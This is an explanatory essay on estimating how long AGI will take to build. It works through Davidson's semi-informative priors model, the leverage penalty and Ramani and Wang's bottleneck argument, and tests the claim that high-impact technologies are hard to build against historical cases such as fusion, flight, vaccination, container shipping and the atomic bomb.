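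That figure follows if each product uses half of the labor and people want the two in fixed proportions. One article and one building together used to take 1 unit of labor. The building still takes 0.5, but the article now takes 0.005, so the same workforce produces 1.98 times as much. Even instant writing would only double output. On the same assumptions, raising output tenfold requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, and raising it a hundredfold requires at least 99%. A larger effect requires automating more tasks, and the last few are likely to be the hardest.

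Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If a discovery requires summarising papers and then moving fluids between test tubes, researchers who automate the summaries still have to wait for the lab work. The economist Matt Clancy compares this to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished. Some growth models predict explosive growth if AI automates all of research, but no acceleration if it automates only part.

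This mechanism is real, so the argument isn't circular. But for a forecaster who has already accounted for the hard cognitive tasks in Davidson's definition of AGI, it mostly adds a reason to doubt the impact. Ramani and Wang think growth is very unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in handling physical objects, which Davidson's definition doesn't require. Software could therefore meet the definition and still change the economy less than people expect.

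Ramani and Wang's 2023 list of obstacles included fine motor control, learning cause and effect, data shortages, and the unwritten knowledge of skilled workers. They argue that clearing all the obstacles is much harder than clearing a few. How much harder depends on how the obstacles are related. With five independent obstacles and a 70% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing them all is 17%. If one advance would clear all five or none, the chance is 70%. They also concede that AI may not need to solve some, or even any, of the technical problems on their list. If each of the five independent obstacles has a 50% chance of needing to be cleared, the chance of getting past them all rises from 17% to 44%.

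Davidson shows how strong the assumption of independence is. Suppose that AGI still needs one or more separate achievements, that each had an optimistic 50% chance in its first year, and that nobody managed any of them between 1956 and 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is left and 0.8% if three are left. The 0.8% figure would be the same if researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 required achievements, because under independence those successes are no evidence about the other three, although most people would find them encouraging.

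Many of the obstacles in The Gradient have nothing to do with building AI. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades. In 1954 people hoped that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, but its share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s, even though the reactors work. Regulation and custom could limit AI in the same way.

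If engineers have a 60% chance of building the software by some date, and institutions then have a 30% chance of letting it transform the economy, the chance of transformation is 18%. A reader who concludes from the 18% alone that the engineers will probably fail is wrong, because they have a 60% chance of succeeding.

### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports this if "extraordinary" claims are improbable ones, but not if they are merely important. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. Importance doesn't have this effect by itself. A lottery ticket may have a 1 in 10 million chance of winning because there are that many combinations, and doubling the jackpot doesn't change that chance.

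Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes series, initially felt that forecasts of transformative AI this century were too wild to accept without very good arguments. He suspects that reactions like this usually come from a simple comparison that makes the claim look unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, a listener can reply that almost none of the perhaps millions of startups become Google. The founder can then explain what is different about theirs. The doubt starts from a count of past cases, so both sides know what evidence would answer it.

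Karnofsky treats the possibility that this is the most important century in history in the same way. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random choice, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which they do.

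Karnofsky's own estimate for this century was 15–30%. Reaching that range from 1 in 1,000 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. That is a high ratio, but detailed evidence about AI could conceivably reach it.

The economic version of the doubt is more directly about impact. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated scientific research might raise that to 100% or more. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable ground for doubt, especially about arrival by 2036, but answers that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run. One projection from that longer record puts the start of explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The size of the change legitimately counts against the forecast here, as it does with the economist's ceiling, because the growth record is separate evidence that both sides can examine. But that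 record bears on what will happen by when, and doesn't show how much research AI requires.

Karnofsky also distrusts rules that would dismiss almost any important claim. Most people who say that their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong, but anyone who rejected all such claims would reject the true ones too. This is a good objection to refusing to look at evidence, but a much weaker one to starting with a low prior that evidence can overcome.

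### The leverage penalty

Another rule lowers a probability in direct proportion to the stakes. It comes from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of lives. The story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a larger number. If the listener's probability falls more slowly than the number rises, the expected number of lives saved grows without limit, and the listener ought to pay.

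Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. One common prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit needed to describe it, so 20 additional bits make it about a million times less likely. But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, and a googol is 10 to the power of 100. That definition takes only a few words, so the prior reduces the hypothesis's probability by a factor far smaller than a googolplex.

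Hanson proposed that the chance of one person being able to decide the fate of N others should shrink roughly as 1/N. Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. If a million people depend on a single decision, only a handful of people can make it, so someone who knows nothing about their own position should think they are very unlikely to be one of them. With the penalty, N lives multiplied by a chance of about 1/N comes to roughly one life, however large N is. If the stranger then tears open the sky, and that sight is a billion times more probable if his story is true than if it is false, the expected number rises to about a billion. The result now depends on the strength of the evidence instead of the number the stranger chose.

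Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of this rule, which may seem to be just what a sceptic about high-impact technology needs, with a physicist whose colleague has found simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The physicist calculates that, if the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive today could then prevent all those lives by destroying themselves first. The physicist considers it impossibly improbable that anyone has so much influence, and so rejects the equations, however well they fit.

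At less absurd scales, the penalty doesn't require this. *Pascal's Muggle* considers a reachable universe that could hold about 10^80 centuries of life, whose future depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The prior chance of being one of those humans is around 10^-68. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome it, and looking around an ordinary room provides far more than that, as long as few other beings have the same experiences. If a googolplex lives were at stake, no human could ever gather enough evidence. Yudkowsky thought some such penalty was necessary but remained uneasy about how it handled these cases.

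The penalty does not depend on how hard something is to build. Suppose that one inventor among eight billion people is certain to build a world-changing machine next year. Each person, knowing nothing else, should give themselves a 1 in 8 billion chance of being the inventor. These chances add up to 1. Applying the penalty leads nearly everyone to conclude correctly that they are not the inventor, but the machine is still certain to arrive. A forecaster who has no part in the work claims no influence over it, so the penalty does not apply to their forecast.

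The leverage penalty also does not distinguish easy technologies from hard ones in the way the claim about impact requires. If AGI takes 100,000 researchers, each has a small share of the influence over it, whereas a person who could build it alone in a weekend would have an extraordinary amount. Any given reader should doubt that they are that person, but this is no reason to doubt that a weekend would be enough. A donor who believes that a single grant will determine the future of AI has good reason to consider the leverage penalty, but should leave it out when estimating how many researcher-years AGI will take.

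## How often transformative developments have occurred

A forecaster with no opinion about the engineering can still count how often the world has changed on the scale of the industrial revolution. Davidson's 2021 model uses the rarity of such changes to set an upper limit on the first-trial probability, and it lays out the steps in enough detail for others to check.

### The update formula

The model's unknown yearly chance of success, called p, could be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, and each year without AGI makes the higher values less likely. A forecaster who wants the chance of success in the coming year needs the average of the possible values, weighted by how probable each one is. Davidson writes this average as E(p), the expected value of p:

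E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

Here γ (gamma) is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, and n is the number of years so far without success. They correspond to m and N in the simple version of the formula. The symbol α (alpha) is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simple version, α is 1.

The term comes from a way of thinking about Laplace's rule. The rule gives the same answers as pretending to have already seen one success and one failure, then calculating the share of successes among all trials, real and pretended. To start from 1 in 300, Davidson in effect pretends to have seen one success and 299 failures. Adding the 64 real failures from 1957 to 2020 lowers the share of successes to 1 in 364.

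Ten virtual successes and 2,990 virtual failures also make 1 in 300, but 64 more failures hardly matter in such a large pile, and the estimate only falls to about 1 in 306. With half a virtual success, it falls to 1 in 428. (Half a success is an odd thing to imagine, but the formula works just as well with fractions.)

Davidson prefers to set the number of virtual successes between 0.5 and 1, mainly because values far outside that range give odd results. Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and then sees 50 failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1 in 600, even though 50 failures are no great surprise at the original odds. If the forecaster uses ten virtual successes instead, even 100 failures only lower the estimate to 1 in 110, although a run that long had just a 37% chance at the original odds.

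The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, connected the number of virtual successes a forecaster should use with reference classes. AGI is loosely linked to several classes whose members vary a lot in difficulty, which is a reason to use few. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use many.

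With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means that, before anyone started, there was an even chance that AGI would arrive within 299 years of effort. A probability of 1 in 50 means an even chance within 49 years.

### An upper limit from two revolutions

Davidson needs to know how rare transformative developments are to put a number on the rule that AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative developments of all kinds. He suggests that human history contains two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

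Two transformative developments in about 10,000 years is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. Using that as the first-trial probability would give about a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036. But technology changed very little in most of those years, so it would be strange to treat 3000 BC like 1957. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so one is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%.

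On this assumption, the chance for 1957 is between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130, depending on how one measures progress. If there were n past developments instead, the chance would be between n/80 and n/260. These fractions imply that all the technological progress in human history equals between 80 and 260 years of progress at the 1957 pace.

Another calculation in the report gives figures of a similar size. Davidson converts the period from 5000 BC to 1956 into modern years to find out how much the centuries before AI research should count. The period comes to 139 modern years if one measures progress by French output per person, 168 by world population, and 220 by the growth of the world economy. Davidson uses French data because France has long records and was fairly close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

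The full report uses the strict end of the range as its limit, so the first-trial probability must be below 1 in 130. The shorter summary allows up to 1 in 100. Both assume that AGI would certainly be transformative. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should double the limit, to 1 in 65, because AGI would then count as a transformation in only half the cases where it arrived.

### An upper limit from ten technologies at once

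The model gives AGI a reasonable chance largely because a scientific field is trying to build it. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a copy of Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other fields' ambitious goals, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead.

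Davidson set the limit of 1 in 100 to keep the expected number of successes among ten transformative technologies below 0.5 in a decade. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 chances, so a constant annual chance would have to be below 1 in 200, half of Davidson's limit. The figures fit much better if 1 in 100 is the estimate from before work began and each field has already failed for 64 years, as AI had. The annual chance has then dropped to 1 in 164, which gives each technology a 5.8% chance of success in the next ten years and makes the expected number of successes 0.58. By the same calculation, Davidson's more aggressive limit of 1 in 300, which is meant to allow 0.25 successes, gives 0.27.

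This limit depends on how long people have worked in the fields. If all ten fields had only just started, the first-trial probability would have to be below about 1 in 191 to keep the expected number under 0.5. The limit also depends on how many of the ten would be transformative. If only five would be, and the expected number of transformations is what must stay under 0.5, the limit for fields as old as AI loosens to about 1 in 27.

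The figure of 0.5 is also much higher than the historical record suggests. At 1 in 130 per year, a decade brings an average of 0.08 transformative developments, and at 1 in 40 it brings 0.25. Someone who trusts the record should divide this smaller number among all the candidates. With ten equally promising technologies, AGI's share would be between 1 in 400 and 1 in 1,300 per year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be between about 3.3% and 1.2%. The limit of 1 in 130 is generous in this respect, because it assigns the whole rate of transformative developments to AGI.

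### How much the limits change the forecast

Davidson published the model in March 2021, before most of the recent progress in AI, so the results below illustrate the argument and are not a current forecast. They assume one virtual success, one trial per calendar year, and a count of failures that starts in 1956. The 1 in 130 row and the 41% are new calculations with the same formula.

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
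|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Optimistic reading of ambitious research fields | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | Ten technologies, fewer than 0.5 successes in a decade | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1 in 130 | Two past transformations, strict end of the range | 7.7% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | Davidson's central estimate | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1.5% | 7% |

An optimist who starts at 1 in 50 and accepts the limit from past transformations has to lower the 2036 forecast from 12% to 7.7%, a moderate change. The limit and the failures up to 2020 have similar effects. If the optimist ignored both, the forecast would be 25%. Counting only the failures lowers it to 12%, and applying only the limit lowers it to 11%.

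The report's final estimate of 8% is higher than the 4.2% in the table because Davidson then adjusts for the faster growth of AI research. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by 4% a year, and Davidson counts each 4% of growth as one trial. The number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, so a calendar year of AI research contains about 2.75 trials.

This adjustment can push the forecast back over the limit. With a 1 in 130 chance per trial, 2.75 trials per year give an annual chance of about 1 in 47, before counting any failures. But the limit is based on the pace of technological progress in general, which a hiring boom in one field barely affects, so anyone who accepts the limit should apply it to the adjusted forecast too.

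A constant chance of 1 in 130 per year, the strict limit, gives about a 12% chance of some transformative development between 2021 and 2036. The loose limit of 1 in 40 gives 33%. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% is below both. The central estimate based on growth in computing power (15%) and the high-end overall estimate (18%) are between the two. Anyone who accepts either of these higher estimates has to believe that progress in AI makes the coming years unusual, or that the strict limit is too strict.

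### A sample of two, or none

Two events are very few for estimating a rate, and historians could easily disagree about the number. The table uses the strict end of the range, n/260.

| Past transformative developments | Strict limit on the first-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 260 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 130 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1 in 65 | 11% |
| 10 | 1 in 26 | 15% |

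A list of ten transformative developments would have to include ones like electricity and the computer, which would group AGI with developments that most people consider much smaller.

Even if everyone agrees that two transformations have occurred, very different underlying rates could have produced that number by chance. If transformations happen at random, at a constant rate per unit of progress, then two in 260 modern years give a standard 90% confidence interval of about 1 in 730 to 1 in 41 per year. The corresponding forecasts for 2036 run from 2% to 13%. That range includes the optimist's 12%, so the record alone is not enough to show that the optimist is wrong.

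AGI would automate nearly all the thinking that people do for a living, and Davidson accepts that the number of past developments with a comparable impact may be zero. Putting zero into the formula gives a limit of zero, which would mean that nothing could ever happen for the first time. It is more sensible to conclude that 260 modern years without a single case make annual rates above about 1 in 87 unlikely. This limit is higher than the 1 in 130 that comes from counting two cases, even though counting none makes AGI look more exceptional.

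Raising the standard of impact leaves fewer past cases, which weakens the evidence about how often such developments occur. This makes the claim that greater impact means greater difficulty harder to support. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, faced the same problem in estimating the risk of a catastrophe from superhuman AI. Such a system is unprecedented, but he still collected reference classes for it, noting that on some accounts they are the best place to start a forecast. A rough starting point is better than none, as long as the forecaster is willing to revise it substantially.

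### What the record counts

The first-trial probability could be higher than the historical rate because the two rest on different information. The historical rate describes an average year with a certain amount of progress, while the first-trial probability describes a year in which an established scientific field is trying to build AGI. Similarly, if a doorbell rings in 1 out of every 130 minutes on average, the chance that it rings in the next minute could be higher than 1 in 130 if someone ordered a pizza half an hour ago.

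Nobody set out to bring about the Industrial Revolution, and no organized research effort produced agriculture, so we can learn little from the record about how often people succeed when they deliberately aim for a transformation. Knowing that a large field is working on AGI should raise the estimated chances of both AGI and a transformative development, and therefore the limit on the chance of AGI. How far the limit should rise depends on the record of ambitious research fields, the reference class with the most weight in Davidson's model.

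The reviewers, who also included the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern, suggested other classes. One is very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, predicting the future, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon. People pursued these, often for centuries, and only the moon flight has succeeded. A much more encouraging class is the time between conceiving a technology and realizing it, such as the roughly one century between Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer and the work of Alan Turing.

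The assumption about progress also has a large effect. Counting calendar years gave a limit of 1 in 5,000, and weighting them by progress raised it at least 38-fold. Some weighting is clearly right, but making it exactly proportional to progress is a guess. Modern years should get less extra weight if transformations depend on a few rare discoveries that general progress does little to speed up, and more if transformations become more likely as existing technologies combine in new ways. Two events, one of them in prehistory, are too little data to show which is true.

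### Arrival and difficulty

Even a perfectly measured historical rate would only limit how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year, not show how much work it takes to build. Suppose a society produces one transformative machine per century. Each machine might take 2,000 researcher-years, with long stretches when nobody tries, or 200,000 researcher-years, with thousands of people working the whole time. The rate is the same in both cases, although the machines in the second case are a hundred times harder to build.

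In Davidson's model, a trial is a year of work by a typical research field, so a low annual chance of success means that a typical field would need many years. This inference from how rarely transformative developments have arrived to how hard they are to build assumes that the historical rate reflects the effort of typical research fields. But the rate comes from the whole of human history, and for most of that time there were no research fields.

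The limit is also the same for very different transformative technologies. Davidson considers how the forecast would change for other goals, such as a computer that plays chess like a grandmaster or an AI far more intelligent than people. The limit does not apply to the chess computer, because it would not transform society. The superintelligent AI would be at least as hard to build as AGI, but the historical argument gives both a limit of 1 in 130. Any difference between their forecasts has to come from other reference classes, or from a higher initial probability that the goal is impossible.

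The argument therefore gives a forecaster a reason to doubt that a transformative technology will arrive in any particular year, which is a weaker claim than the one it was meant to support. The technology might not arrive that year because it is hard to build, because too few people have tried to build it, or because something it depends on has not been invented yet.

### Using the same failures twice

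The first-trial probability must not already reflect the failures that the model counts afterwards, but they can get in by several routes.

If the 260 modern years of progress used to calculate the historical rate run up to 2020, they include the 64 years since 1956, in which no transformative development occurred. Using those years to set the first-trial probability and then also treating them as failures counts them twice. Leaving them out of the rate gives two developments in 196 years, or 1 in 98, and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.7% to 9%. The error is fairly small here because the earlier centuries contain most of the progress.

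A forecaster might start counting failures long before 1956, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work. Davidson tests a start in 5000 BC, which adds the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years of failure. At a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, this lowers the 2036 forecast from 8.9% to between 4% and 5%. But a forecaster who took the limit of 1 in 130 from those same centuries would make a larger mistake by also counting them as failed attempts at AGI, which would wrongly cut the forecast from 7.7% to roughly 4%.

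The argument from ten technologies has the same weakness. When people say in 2020 that they expect fewer than 0.5 successes in the coming decade, they already know that none of the ten has succeeded. If they converted that limit into a 1 in 200 chance per year for each technology, used it as the first-trial probability and then lowered it to account for 64 years of failure, the expected number of successes would drop to 0.37, below the 0.5 they stated. Davidson's looser limit of 1 in 100 roughly avoids this.

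To combine several versions of the model, Davidson gives each one an initial weight, then lowers the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely. He insists that the initial weights must not take into account past failures to build AGI, since the later adjustment already does and they would be counted twice.

Davidson's preference for low starting values is harder to defend. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. After 64 failures, that probability rises to 29% if the first-trial probability was 1 in 100, 37% if it was 1 in 50, and 67% if it was 1 in 10. Davidson finds the last figure implausible and takes it as a strong reason to set the first-trial probability below 1 in 20, and a weak reason to set it below 1 in 100. It is reasonable to check whether a starting belief leads to an absurd conclusion, but anyone who lowers the first-trial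 probability because of what the 64 failures would otherwise imply counts those failures twice, first in choosing the starting value and again when the formula updates on them.

### Objections to the trial model

Researchers build on earlier work, so AI research is not a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the model assigns the highest chance to the very first year. Davidson discusses this objection at length in a reply to Hájek and Strasser's review. A commenter on Epoch AI's guide went further, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to connect its probability with the success of all later ones, and called the resulting prior useless.

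The objection to the first trial is partly about how the model is presented. The model can also be described without trials, as a probability distribution over the total number of years AGI will take. In the central case, there is a 50% chance that it takes no more than 299 years. This distribution is meaningful whether or not 1957 was a real attempt, but it still puts too much probability on the early years.

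Davidson tested how much this matters with a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed. In this version, the chance of AGI is very low at first and overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. In the central case, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. It rises because early failure is expected when several achievements are needed, so it is weaker evidence that AGI is hard. Requiring the achievements to happen in a set order has a similar but stronger effect.

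These results depend on not knowing how many achievements remain and on keeping the 100-year chance fixed. Someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred independent breakthroughs, and who fixes a low chance over 500 years instead of 100, can reach a very low forecast for 2036. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in that view, but gives it some weight.

Davidson expects that a different mathematical form would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument for this is not conclusive. Raising the first-trial probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 changes the forecast by a factor of six. The trials are unrealistic, as critics say, but the choice of starting value matters more, and a more realistic model would still need one.

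In an appendix, Davidson considers whether the method would give too much probability to "crazy events", such as the arrival of the Messiah. Besides the differences in effort and feasibility that he uses to set aside the philosopher's stone, he points out that some events have clear precursors. Settling Mars in large numbers, for example, would first require years of visible preparation. A forecaster who sees no such preparation can rule out a Martian city in the near future without any model. It would be better to use the model to estimate when the preparation will begin.

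## What historical cases show

Records of individual technologies often include dates, staff and budgets, so they allow a more direct comparison of impact with difficulty than a count of past transformations, which leaves out how much work each one took. The technologies in the table cover all four combinations of large or small impact with hard or easy development. An impact counts as "large" here if the technology changed health, trade, travel, war or energy supply across much of the world, which is a lower bar than "transformative". Costs are in the money of the time.

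| Technology | Impact so far | Time to a first useful version | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | None yet, but people expect it to be large | More than 70 years, unfinished | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Powered aeroplane | Large | 4 years for the Wright brothers, about a century for everyone | Under $1,000 for the Wrights |
| Atomic bomb | Large | 6.5 years after the discovery of fission | About $2 billion, with some 125,000 workers at the peak |
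| Smallpox vaccination | Large | 2 years from first trial to publication | One country doctor |
| Container shipping | Large | About 3 years from plan to first voyage | One company and a few engineers |
| Concorde | Small | 13 years from treaty to passenger service | More than £1 billion |
| Wheeled suitcase | Small | Under 2 years | Four casters and a strap |

### Fusion and flight

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. A fusion power station could run on abundant fuel without emitting greenhouse gases. To build one, engineers have to heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees and hold it together away from the walls, usually with magnets. Researchers have worked on this since the 1950s.

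In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from a working power station. No other machine had produced a net gain by August 2026, according to a Commonwealth Fusion Systems blog post, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The company hopes to be next, and its demonstration reactor was about 80% complete in July, but Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that the company gave no new completion date.

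The largest public project is ITER, an international experimental reactor in southern France that will not supply any electricity. Workers installed the seventh of its core's nine modules in late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Research is scheduled to start in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel most power station designs would use, in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The same article reports that the five European sections of the reactor's steel vessel took more than 2 million hours of work, or roughly 1,100 person-years.

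Private fusion companies are more optimistic. According to an industry survey covered in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), they had raised $14.24 billion over six years by July 2026, and 71% of the firms surveyed expect a fusion plant to be supplying a grid by the 2030s. But they still need materials that can withstand neutrons, more efficient equipment and a way to produce enough tritium, the article adds. ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026) puts the first commercial plants between the end of this decade and the middle of the next, with large-scale use between 2040 and 2050.

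Fusion is a good example for the view that high-impact technologies are hard to build, although its 70-year history somewhat overstates the difficulty. In 1976 American officials drew up several schedules for fusion and warned that at the slowest pace a practical system might never be built. For most years since, US spending has been well below its late-1970s level after inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, the government's fusion science programme received $790 million in 2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised more than that in a single round the next year. Even so, decades of modestly funded work and several unsolved problems are strong evidence that fusion is hard. Its impact is less certain, because solar, wind and ordinary nuclear power already produce electricity with low emissions.

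Heavier-than-air flight is harder to classify. George Cayley, an English engineer, sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. In the 1890s Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent about $70,000, most of it from the US War Department, on a powered aeroplane that fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December. Nine days after the second crash, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew their own powered aeroplane. They had started work in 1899 and spent less than $1,000.

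The Wrights benefited from other people's work. They had learned a lot from Lilienthal's glides, and car makers had improved the petrol engine so much that the brothers' mechanic could build a suitable one in six weeks. Someone forecasting in 1899 needed to know how much work remained, and that work took two bicycle makers four years. A historian who counts all the attempts since Cayley would call the airplane hard to invent.

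### Vaccination and containers

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took fluid from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Cowpox is a mild disease related to smallpox. When Jenner exposed the boy to smallpox some weeks later, the boy didn't fall ill. Jenner published the method in 1798. It needed no new equipment and no understanding of viruses, because a naturally occurring infection produced the immunity.

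Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century alone, so preventing it was enormously valuable. Getting the vaccine to everyone took much longer than inventing it. The World Health Organization began its intensified eradication campaign in 1967, spent about $300 million with its partners, and declared the disease gone in 1980. The campaign relied on a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive in hot countries and a simple forked needle, neither of which existed when Edward Jenner developed the first smallpox vaccine in 1796.

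Vaccination also fits the selection argument poorly. In 1770 almost everyone feared smallpox and nobody had a safe way to prevent it, yet in 1774 a farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and sons with cowpox. Few people were running medical experiments, so the lack of a vaccine was weak evidence that one was hard to develop.

Container shipping needed even less science. In April 1956 the trucking businessman Malcom McLean sent 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted oil tanker. Dockers normally loaded cargo piece by piece, which cost nearly $6 a ton. McLean's staff estimated that loading the boxes cost about 16 cents a ton. Trucks, cranes and steel boxes already existed, so the engineers mainly had to design strong corners, locks and lifting gear.

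Shipping containers eventually made it cheap to manufacture goods on one continent and sell them on another, but ports first had to rebuild their docks, unions had to agree to new working practices, and companies argued about standard sizes through much of the 1960s. This took a great deal of effort, but little of it was research. More recently, adoption also lagged behind the technical work for IPv6, a new system of internet addresses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology’s Commercial Success* that engineers had fully defined IPv6 by 1996. At the end of 2017 it still carried only between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on where people measured it.

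### Concorde and the suitcase

Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner in 1962. Concorde first flew in 1969 and began carrying passengers in January 1976. It cruised at twice the speed of sound, which heated its skin to around 100°C and required air intakes that adjusted continuously to keep the engines from stalling. Development was supposed to cost around £150 million but came to more than £1 billion.

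Supersonic airliners show that a technology can be very difficult to build and still change very little. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last commercial flight was in 2003. They carried a few wealthy travellers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, while nearly everyone else kept flying at subsonic speeds. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for only about seven months, and the United States cancelled its own in 1971 before completing a prototype.

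The wheeled suitcase was a small invention and easy to build. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, attached casters and a strap to a suitcase after carrying heavy bags through an airport, and received a patent in 1972. People had used wheels for more than 5,000 years by then, so the wheeled suitcase's late arrival had little to do with how hard it was to build.

### The atomic bomb

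In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He based this on experiments in which most of the particles fired at atoms missed and the process used far more energy than it released.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could trigger more reactions, and so on. But he didn't know which element would behave like this, and his own search failed.

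In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Within months, other physicists found that each split released extra neutrons, as Szilard's idea required. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the element. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb light enough for an aircraft seem possible.

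The US government's first grant for the work, in early 1940, was $6,000. The army took over in 1942, and the Manhattan Project tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. That was less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech and about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. By then the project had spent nearly $2 billion.

More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, is chemically almost identical to the rest, and weighs about 1% less, so separating it took enormous factories.

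The atomic bomb shows that a technology with huge effects can arrive soon and still be hard to build. Someone in 1933 who dismissed an atomic weapon because it would change war too much would have been badly wrong about the date, but would have had a good case that it would be difficult to build. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, enough to fund a peacetime physics project for 40 years at a generous $50 million a year. The bomb could probably have been built for less, because the army was in a hurry and paid for several methods of producing the fissile material at once.

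The atomic bomb looks less exceptional when compared with the B-29, the bomber that dropped it on Japan. The B-29 cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, which was more than the bomb cost, even though the bomb had the larger impact. This isn't a clean comparison of research effort, because much of the B-29 money paid for nearly 4,000 aircraft.

The atomic bomb's expected impact was weak evidence about how hard it would be to build. The size of the explosion depends on the energy each nucleus releases when it splits, while most of the cost came from the scarcity of uranium-235. If natural uranium were mostly uranium-235, the bomb would be just as destructive but far cheaper. Physicists in 1939 already knew how scarce uranium-235 was, which was much stronger evidence about the work ahead than the number of people a bomb could kill.

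The selection argument would not have helped in 1939 either, because nobody could have seriously tried to build a fission bomb before the discovery of fission. The bomb was both powerful and hard to build, as the claim about impact predicts, but this match did not come from earlier builders trying and failing.

### Davidson's list of successes

Davidson gives 11 examples of research efforts that produced major advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes them in ten entries. Counting the DNA entry as two achievements gives 11 periods with that same median and the supplement's mean of 78 years.

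| Advance | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
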